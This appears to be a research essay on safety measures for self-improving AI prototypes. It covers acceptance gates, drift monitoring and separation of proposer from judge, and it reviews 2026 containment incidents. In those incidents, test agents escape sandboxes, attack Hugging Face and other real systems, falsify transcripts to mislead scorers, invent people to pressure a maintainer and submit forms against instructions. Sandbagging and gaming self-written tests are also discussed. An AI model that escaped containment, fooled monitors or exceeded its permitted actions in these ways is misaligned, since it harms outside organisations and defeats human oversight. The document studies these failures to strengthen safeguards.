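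Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has two findings on AI research. There is no significant acceleration from end to end, and AI is automating some components while people remain involved. The Russian news report iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* gives the figures behind them:

- Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists.
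- AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code.
- The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still had to amend about 88%.
- Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.
- An index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, against 0.091 before.

The last figure is the most direct evidence about speed. Progress was about 30% faster after April, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Google DeepMind could neither confirm nor rule out a speed-up with the data it had. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

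The code figures help explain why automating many tasks need not speed up model development as a whole. According to iXBT, people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. If these tasks take up most of the time between one model and the next, faster coding can shorten that time only a little.

Google's leaders have described self-improvement more enthusiastically than the company's safety report does. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the track of recursive self-improvement. That is compatible with the report, since Gemini can help build its successor without measurably speeding up the work. Kavukcuoglu's account is harder to reconcile with the report, because in an interview that Mint dates to 30 November he attributed the laboratory's faster progress to self-improvement.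 The models that followed Argon may have sped up the work, or he may have been speaking loosely. The report is stronger evidence because it includes a comparison over time and he gave none.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and 12 senior employees are a small and not very independent sample. The companies also have conflicting incentives, since a high figure may impress investors while a low one may postpone expensive safeguards. A more basic problem is that the figures cover only some of what matters for safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. Anthropic's 26%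 and Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests don't measure either of these.

### The objection that early prototypes are too weak

Someone who thinks that protecting a first prototype wastes money could cite these measurements. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and more than two years after AlphaEvolve's first practical use, Google DeepMind still could not detect a significant acceleration of its research. The skeptic would argue that if a laboratory with much better models shows so little sign of improving out of control, the first crude version of a search algorithm surely won't do so. On this view, the company should leave that version unprotected and spend the money on a later one that can do damage, and thresholds exist to let it wait until then.

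Tests can miss abilities. OpenAI regards a one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to get results out of models. Its testers try to allow for this by using the strongest settings, versions of the model that almost never refuse, and the best available supporting software. But a search algorithm is itself a kind of supporting software, so a new prototype might be the first thing to show that an earlier test underestimated the same model.

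Small tests can also miss rare dangerous programs. Suppose testers ask a model for 300 programs and none is dangerous. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But at a rate just below 1%, a search through 10,000 candidates would still produce almost a hundred dangerous ones. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need to check about 30,000 programs and find none dangerous.

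A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance among the abilities to study, and suggests using a cautious upper estimate where underperformance can't be ruled out. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed.

The reply is convincing only for some prototypes. A small model that has learned only to write truck-loading rules has little hidden ability to miss, while a general model that can write almost any kind of program may have a lot. If a search algorithm uses a general model, the company should already be protecting that model, and should keep doing so even if the new loop around it is weak. The objection is strongest for narrow systems built from weak parts. These probably include most early prototypes, but not the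 ones that worry people.

Whether a prototype needs protection depends on how large the error in its test could be and how quickly its ability might grow before the next test. The mere possibility that a test missed something is not enough, because that is true of every test and would give the laboratory no way to choose which prototypes to protect.

### Gradual and sudden progress

Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) called for proactive planning in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, which announced Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*. The approach assumes that progress will be roughly gradual, meaning that abilities should not leap while computing power and research effort grow steadily. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because research effort could itself grow very quickly if AI systems begin to supply it.

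*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines a faster possibility, in which automated research improves AI software, which then does better research, without needing more chips. A fixed supply of computing power could slow this process by limiting how many experiments can run at once, as could the months it may take to train each new generation. Forethought finds plausible ways around both obstacles, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is a very small example. Forethought therefore wants robust safeguards in place before companies automate AI research, and monitoring for early signs of an explosion.

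The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. The US think tank IFP sees empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much this would speed up gains in AI's abilities. Experts at a workshop disagreed about the speed and impact of such automation, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the researchers at leading AI companies interviewed for a Gladstone AI report in October 2026 thought recursive self-improvement might begin within 3 to 12 months, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*. These forecasts come from people close to the work, but it's unclear what would count as the beginning of self-improvement, and it needn't bring an immediate jump in ability.

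An invented example shows how much depends on the speed. A prototype's ability has a score, and it becomes dangerous at 100. The company tests it once a month and needs three months to build the safeguards, so it chooses a lower score, the trigger, at which to start building. In the worst case the prototype is just below the trigger at one test. The company finds out a month later and finishes the safeguards three months after that, by which time the score has had four months to grow. If it grows by g points a month, and the tests may understate it by up to m points, the trigger must be no higher than

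100 − 4g − m

If the score grows by 5 points a month and the tests are perfectly accurate, the company can wait until the score reaches 80. If the test results may be 15 points too low, the company must start at 65. If the score grows by 10 points a month, it must start at 60 even with perfectly accurate tests. At 25 points a month it must start at zero, so the safeguards have to be ready at about the time the prototype first runs.

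A company that expects gradual progress can therefore begin with frequent tests and postpone the expensive measures. It should probably schedule the tests by computing power and research effort as well as by the calendar, since the Google DeepMind assumption is about those two inputs. But self-improvement makes past growth a poor guide for setting the trigger. Suppose the company set the trigger at 80 because the score had been rising by 5 points a month, and growth doubles once the prototype reaches 80. The score then reaches 100 in two months, when the safeguards are still at least a month from completion.

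## Why checking the first version does not cover the versions it produces

A laboratory's test of a prototype covers only the version tested. If the prototype then changes itself, the next version is untested, and the old result still holds only if the change didn't affect anything the test relied on. This problem arises only when a system changes its search procedure or its underlying model, not when it just finds better answers.

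A change elsewhere in a system can also make an old safeguard useless, even if the safeguard itself stays the same. In their survey of self-improving robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an updated controller may behave in ways that the designers of its safety guard did not plan for. They want developers to record, for each change, which safeguards depend on the changed part, what they rechecked and which hazards remain.

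### Changes that reach the safeguards

Suppose the truck firm lets its search edit its own code. If the weight check runs on a separate computer that the search cannot write to, a bad edit may waste time or produce poor rules, but the check still rejects overloaded trucks. If the weight check is part of the code that the search may edit, a single edit can weaken it for every later version. This can happen without any intent on the search's part, as long as the edit raises the score.

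Chen and colleagues describe how researchers concluded from cases like this that controls must run outside a running agent, because whatever influences the agent can also affect any control inside it.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare two faults in an AI agent that writes code. If the agent stores an unsafe repair, the fault affects later tasks that use it. If the agent rewrites its procedure for admitting new skills to skip the security checks, it can then admit any number of unsafe repairs. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues more generally that a change to the mechanism that revises rules can damage the ability to detect later faults.

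On the first day, the two versions of the truck search could pass the same tests. A laboratory that examines only what a prototype does would miss the difference between them, so it also has to check what the prototype can change.

### What an acceptance gate can promise

The obvious remedy is to check every change before the system adopts it. An acceptance gate does this by accepting or rejecting each proposed change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk bounded while the system goes on improving without end. The analysis uses two numbers for each step n:

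- δₙ, the false acceptance rate, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe.
- TPRₙ, the true acceptance rate, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is safe.

Scrivens then requires two things of the gate:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

Suppose a safety check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe changes at every step. If its errors are independent, the probability that it stops all of 100 unsafe changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 unsafe changes, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. Even a check that stops 99% of unsafe changes will therefore almost certainly let one through over a long enough run.

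Now suppose the gate gets stricter, so that its error at step n is 1% divided by n². The error is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and 0.01% at the tenth. All the errors add up to about 1.6%, so the chance of stopping every unsafe change stays above 98% however many steps there are.

The second condition rules out a gate that is safe but useless because it rejects everything. If the true acceptance rates have a finite sum, the expected number of improvements the system adopts is also finite, even if it runs forever.

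Scrivens's main theorem is that a certain kind of gate cannot meet both conditions. The gate in question is a classifier, which looks at measurable features of a change and predicts whether the change is safe. Safe and unsafe changes often look alike, so a stricter classifier rejects more of both. The theorem rests on this inequality:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β are constants that depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², the theorem's assumptions allow a β above one half. TPRₙ then shrinks enough faster than 1/n that its sum is finite. The same argument works for any error that shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1.

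An example shows how severe this can be. Suppose the gate measures one feature, whose values follow a bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with the averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier on the 1%/n² schedule would then perform as follows:

| Step | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.5% |
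| 10 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

The last column sums to about 0.25 over all steps. So even if every future proposal were safe, the gate would accept an average of 0.25 changes in total, and the system would most likely never improve.

A company that plans a limited number of steps can do better. Scrivens calculates the most safe changes a classifier could accept, with the same two bell curves, if the company tolerates an average of one false acceptance per run. The maximum is about 9 in 100 steps, about 33 in 10,000 steps, and about 87 in a million steps. Longer runs bring rapidly diminishing returns, but 9 improvements may be enough for a laboratory trial, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for runs of up to about 100 steps.

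The theorem also assumes that no set of features belongs to safe changes alone, and that the mix of proposals stays the same as the system improves. In principle, it does not apply to errors that shrink more slowly than any of these powers but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). It also covers only changes to continuous quantities, such as a model's weights. A search like AlphaEvolve edits program code, which changes in discrete steps, and Scrivens says that the result may not apply directly in such cases. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a system that retrains its own model than to one that rewrites its own loop.

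### What a verifier adds, and how far to trust the proof

A verifier accepts a change only if it can prove the result safe. If its proofs are sound, its false acceptance rate is zero at every step, so the first condition holds. The verifier can still accept useful changes.

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that engineers know to be safe by a margin m. It also needs L, the most that behaviour can shift per unit of change in the settings. It accepts any version whose settings are within m/L of the original's. Suppose a vehicle's controller stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle on a set of routes, and changing its settings by one unit can move its path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than half a unit is then safe on those routes.

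This meets the second condition in a rather weak sense. The verifier can accept infinitely many versions, but all of them must stay close to the first. The condition depends only on how many versions are accepted, not on how much the system improves. To go further, engineers would have to prove a later version safe and measure distances from there. Scrivens calculates how many ordinary training steps fit inside the safe distance for language models of four sizes. The number falls from about 12 for a toy model to about 2 for one with 7 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the leading systems. So even a proof that the first version is safe would cover only a few steps of further training.

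The method also needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can measure as a distance, which is hard to write for a general model. Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2 and counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes within the permitted distance passed, but so did 92 of the 100 larger changes outside it. The formula gave a distance of about 97, which Scrivens cut to 2.53 "for meaningful demonstration". The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the formula, and it provides no evidence about sabotage or theft.

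The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, but its central inequality is standard, as Scrivens says, and the proof of the main theorem is short enough for a mathematician to check in an afternoon. Other parts are less careful. An appendix extends the result to a changing mix of proposals by claiming that a sum converges because it stays below a certain bound, but that bound grows with the number of steps. The preprint also describes a finite sum of errors as making the system "almost surely" safe for ever, although the 1%/n² gate has a nearly 2% chance of letting something through.

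The trade-off between strictness and usefulness seems well supported. The preprint's prediction that "verification-based safety will be mathematically required" has much less support, because many systems fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

In simulations that Luo and colleagues describe, the best strictness for a gate on updates varied. When a robot was learning to push objects, the strictest gate admitted none of the proposed updates and a looser one admitted 31.6%, but in separate runs the robot learned best when it adopted every update. In another simulation, a robot's software got worse within a few rounds when it accepted every revision. When each revision first had to beat the current version, the success rate rose from 51% to 67%. These gates measured performance at a task. Gating for safety is harder, because a harmful change may improve performance.

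### Measuring drift from the first version

A company that cannot prove that each change is safe could instead watch for gradual departures from the original. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAHOO* with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They gave it 189 tasks, split equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Their system scored each answer and prompted the model to improve it, for up to 20 rounds.

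The system has three safeguards. It checks each answer against explicit rules, such as a ban on invented facts. It estimates the risk that quality will fall back to an earlier level. It also calculates a Goal Drift Index, which compares the new answer with the first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Here, "distribution" means a shift in the overall pattern of recent answers. The researchers set the weights and the 0.44 alarm level using a small set of trial tasks. The process stops if drift exceeds that level.

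Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, while average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke no rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on the truthfulness questions, and more than half of those violations were fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that safeguards can preserve alignment during self-improvement. They did not test the system without the safeguards, so alignment drift might have stayed just as low without them. The model itself did not change, because the system only prompted it again for a better answer. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

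The index has a weakness that matters more for a system that edits code. If an answer's meaning changed as much as the index can measure but the other measures stayed the same, the drift would be only 0.38, below the alarm level. Such a large change would usually affect the other measures too, but deleting one line that checks permissions might barely affect any of them.

Measuring each version against the first can reveal when many small steps add up to a large change. A system that compared each version only with the one before could approve every step. But a fault already present in the first version does not count as drift, as the researchers acknowledge. The first check therefore matters more under this method, because every later check uses its result as the standard.

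### Faults that later versions inherit

Gong and colleagues compare self-improvement to evolution, in which new variants appear, some are selected, and their descendants inherit their traits. They imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. If developers later train a model on records of that work, the model may learn the trick too, in which case deleting the saved skill will no longer remove it.

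Selection can increase harmful behavior even when the proposed versions are no worse than before. In another of their examples, one proposed version takes harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30%. Choosing at random would average 20%. If the search always chooses the second because it completes more tasks, the rate is 30%, and later versions start from that rate.

So far this is mostly a framework. Gong and colleagues cite some experiments in which faults survived a single step. Hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models persisted through later safety training, and models picked up traits from other models' output even when the text never mentioned those traits. They caution that the safety studies they build on do not necessarily show risk accumulating over many rounds of self-improvement. There is good evidence that faults can pass from one version to the next. It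 is reasonable to infer that they will build up over a long series, but nobody has properly tested this.

Changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Gong and colleagues list as an open problem. Suppose each truck can carry 10.5 tonnes, but the firm's limit is 10. One change speeds up scoring by using estimated weights, which may understate a load by up to 0.4 tonnes. Another raises the limit to 10.4 tonnes. With either change alone, no truck carries more than 10.4 tonnes, but with both, a truck may carry 10.8. A gate that tests each change separately on the original version would pass both, so it has to test the resulting version.

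When a fault gets through, the company can roll the system back to an earlier version, but this may not undo the harm. If the truck firm restores its old scoring program after a month, it still has the loading rules that scored best under the faulty one, and some axles may already have broken. The firm would have to find every rule that descended from the bad change and retest or discard it. Without good records, it might have to discard the whole month's work, including rules that were fine. Gong and colleagues add that developers should keep testing after a repair, because a system that scores as well as it did before the fault may still contain some trace of it.

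### Separating the power to propose from the power to judge

If the part of a system that proposes changes can also approve them, a single fault in that part can let a bad change through. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts that avoids this by dividing the work among three components. The first writes changes but cannot apply them. The second, a language model, can reject changes but cannot write any. The third applies a change only if it has passed both the language model's review and a set of fixed mechanical checks. The language model looks for problems that no fixed rule could catch, such as an instruction that merely memorises a test case.

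*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to searches like AlphaEvolve. In the paper's system, EvoTrias, the agent that writes candidate programs is given the objective and a score but cannot read the scoring program. Its instructions forbid this, and the surrounding software blocks any attempt. Where possible, the scoring program also runs as an isolated service. The researchers say that the rival systems they compared leave the scoring program readable, so a search can tailor its candidates to the test cases. They report that giving the agent access to the judging inflates its scores.

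EvoTrias also beat those rivals on three sets of benchmarks, according to its developers. If that holds up, this safeguard reduces performance little or not at all, which makes it easier to justify for a prototype whose danger is uncertain.

Luo and colleagues describe an agent in a robot simulation that wrote its own test of success. The test counted 699 later attempts as successes, but about 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the test. This is one run of one system, but it illustrates how quickly a faulty test can spoil the learning that depends on it.

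A serious objection to keeping the judge fixed is that as a system improves, it may find weaknesses that its original tests never covered, and a fixed judge will miss them. Chen and colleagues found at least five separate lines of work in 2026 that let the judge improve alongside the system, but consider it an open question whether this prevents a system from confirming its own mistakes.

They also describe an encouraging case in which an automated system called A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks without human help. Partway through, it detected that its internal scores were rising while performance on an outside target was not, and began to treat those high internal scores as a warning sign. It could do this only because it had the outside target for comparison.

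Gong and colleagues would let the judge change, provided that approval stays with an authority that the proposed change cannot alter or replace. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* explains that this condition is needed because a guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to a standard that stays stable during the judgment. The standard can be replaced later, but the system should not rewrite it while using it. Even a separate judge can be wrong, because two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots.

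If a system can alter its own procedure or model, the company has to set up this separation before the system adopts its first change. If the company waits, an earlier change may already have weakened the checks. This is a strong reason to begin safety measures no later than the prototype, but passing a check at that point justifies running only the version that passed.

Later versions need their own checks, though not every edit needs the full set. Gong and colleagues would reserve the strictest checks for changes to shared components, the judge and the procedure for making further changes. Chen and colleagues found that nobody has a method for showing that a system will not improve itself past a given threshold, so a company cannot yet replace these repeated checks with a single certificate at the start.

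## Whether containment holds during internal testing

Each of these repeated checks runs an untested version, so the laboratory depends on containment to limit what that version can reach while it runs. Containment usually means a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. OpenAI now wants such limits to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that the limits on their tests had failed.

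### Why testing strains containment

A company tests a model to find out the most it can do. If the model refuses a hacking task, the testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded, so they often switch off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and replies in released products. They may also give the model tools and a lot of computing time. Containment then has to make up for the missing protections. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

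After its models escaped in July, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding computers during the same kind of test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that restoring the missing protections, ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A laboratory therefore has to contain a model's behaviour under test, even though that behaviour is a poor guide to what a customer's copy would do.

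Hard tasks put further strain on containment. Testing the strongest models requires problems they can barely solve, and some of these turn out to be impossible. In OpenAI's July test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they improvised. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

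### The July incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, with tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

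The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked, although at first they had seemed to be after the answers to the test. The agents could already produce the answers, but they had read that the test would also check how they found them. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. A laboratory therefore cannot prevent this kind of attack just by making sure that it would not raise a system's score, because the system may act on a mistaken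 idea of how that score is calculated.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. During training in May, agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it, and testing resumed because the leaders handling the problem did not know what the team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts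 that it should have responded sooner to some of them.

OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

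The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues covers only part of these events. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say they noted every important removal. They did not examine the warnings during training or the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI alone.

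### Connections that testers believed were closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional network to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, nothing had been set up to block it.

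In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. When Anthropic wrote its report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents only by reviewing its records, about three months after the earliest one.

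OpenAI (2026) reports a similar problem with the same testing company. During an Irregular test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site's address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Again, the testers had told the model that it was offline. If several laboratories use one contractor's test environment, a mistake there can expose outsiders to all of their prototypes.

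The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, while Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but it warns against concluding much from three incidents. Even the model that stopped had already broken into a company's application, so the laboratory could not have relied on its restraint instead of isolation.

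### What agents did with internet access left on

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems. The runs show how agents behave when they aren't cut off from the internet, but they don't measure how often containment fails.

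Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being vigilant. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

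AISI's instructions made this behaviour more likely. They listed the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake also made the task look impossible by permitted means. The instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, though, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

### Why these incidents give no failure rate

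These numbers are hard to turn into probabilities. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's 10 out of 122 come to about 1 in 12, which is almost 2,000 times as high. But the two rates cover different kinds of runs. Every AISI run had an open connection and the same kind of difficult task, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had any reason to look for it. OpenAI has not given an exact total for its July agents, and because they shared what they learned, one agent's discovery could lead to hundreds of intrusions.

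To estimate how often a closed sandbox fails, a laboratory would need to know how often a system tried to get past a working barrier and how often it succeeded, including the times nobody noticed. None of the three has published these figures. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found more in October, after it extended its review beyond hacking tests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one case, after a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another, the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it.

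Anthropic says these later cases had minimal effects. The cases still weaken the objection that models overstep only when testers tell them to attack something. This is relevant to a search algorithm because its developers would usually ask for a better loading rule or a faster kernel, not an attack.

### What OpenAI changed, and what still got out

After July, OpenAI began moving model-written code onto more isolated machines. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

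OpenAI replaced the live internet with an "offline world" of stored web pages for training its most advanced models, which can still practise browsing and using applications there. On 20 September, a model in training escaped this offline world through a configuration error, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI discovered this itself, and neither report mentions any damage. The incident was far less serious than the one in July, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its containment, while the model was still in training and before any formal test of the finished version.

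OpenAI then paused the training and had teams of its own agents attack the containment. It had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. They also escaped from virtual machines and discovered hidden ways to communicate. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet they could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the weaknesses, restarted training on 1 October, and made such attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

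The remaining connections are hard to eliminate. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside access. OpenAI also acknowledges that stronger models may find as yet unknown weaknesses. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, an OpenAI security engineer explained in September that thousands of researchers build and alter the training environments, which depend on many different resources. Infocom also reports Steven Adler's argument that cutting whole data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them, which he doubted was worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI's less drastic approach cuts off the models but not the researchers.

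OpenAI plans to keep this training offline until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic has also restricted live internet access in its internal tests, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

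### Starting early without relying on isolation

The incidents are strong evidence that safety measures must be in place by the time internal testing begins, since measures introduced at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The signs of trouble in May suggest that even the start of testing may be too late if a model learns to get around restrictions during training.

The same record shows that isolation alone is not enough. The tests at Irregular are weaker evidence for this because they lacked the isolation everyone assumed they had, and checking the connections beforehand might have prevented the incidents. In July, however, agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, through flaws nobody had known about. Careful engineers can make such flaws rarer, but they can't anticipate every flaw they would need to test for.

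A second safeguard, such as monitoring, helps most if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose isolation stops 99 out of 100 attempts to escape, and monitoring catches 9 out of 10 of those that succeed. If the two fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets out unnoticed. Now suppose half of the successful escapes also let the system alter the records that the monitor reads, so that the monitor misses all of those. The chance of an unnoticed escape becomes

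0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055

or about 1 in 180. The second safeguard is still worth having, but the risk is more than five times what the company calculated.

The July agents tried to alter such records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Where the agents gave reasons, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, but the falsifications could also have misled a monitor reading the transcripts. A laboratory should therefore keep the monitor's records where the system under test cannot alter them, for the same reason that it prevents the system from accessing the scoring program.

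### When the lesson carries over to a search algorithm

All these incidents involved language-model agents, which act, look at the result and decide what to do next. In AlphaEvolve, as its developers described it in 2025, the language model only suggests edits to a program, so it can't spend days exploring a network.

But the loop then runs the program, which can do anything its machine allows. The lesson therefore also applies when a search runs generated code on a machine with access to other machines. OpenAI's new isolation rules cover any work that executes model-generated code, whether or not an agent is in charge. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately.

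Selection could also have some of the effect that the agents' persistence had in July, because a search would keep and build on any candidate that happened to raise its own score by reaching the scoring program's files. Similarly, attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common during a training run that contributed to OpenAI's internal model, and training reinforced them. A search algorithm also has a database for sharing discoveries, whereas the July agents had to improvise a way to share theirs.

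The truck firm can contain its search easily. A loading rule needs only the weights of the crates and returns only a list of loads, so the firm can run every candidate on a computer with no network connection. The language model may need a connection if it runs in someone else's data centre, but it can run on a different machine from the candidates, with only program text and scores passing between the two. A kernel search is harder to isolate because its candidates have to run on the specialised chips they are meant to speed up, which may be in a shared data centre.

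The comparison with July becomes much closer if engineers replace the language model with an agent that can use tools, as in EvoTrias. The agent can itself look for a way around a restriction, so isolating only the machine that runs its candidate programs would not contain the agent.

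## Who oversees a prototype that only the company can see

While only the company can see the prototype, the person who decides whether an agent-driven search may run, and behind which barriers, usually works for the company.

Oversight at this stage depends on who may stop the work, who may see the evidence, and who is told when something goes wrong. A company can handle any one of these well and neglect the others. Suppose the truck firm's search breaks into a supplier's computer. The engineer on duty can stop the search within a minute. Finding out how it got in requires the firm's logs, which the firm might not show to an outside evaluator. The supplier needs to change its passwords, but it won't know that until someone tells it.

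### The company knows most and has most reason to continue

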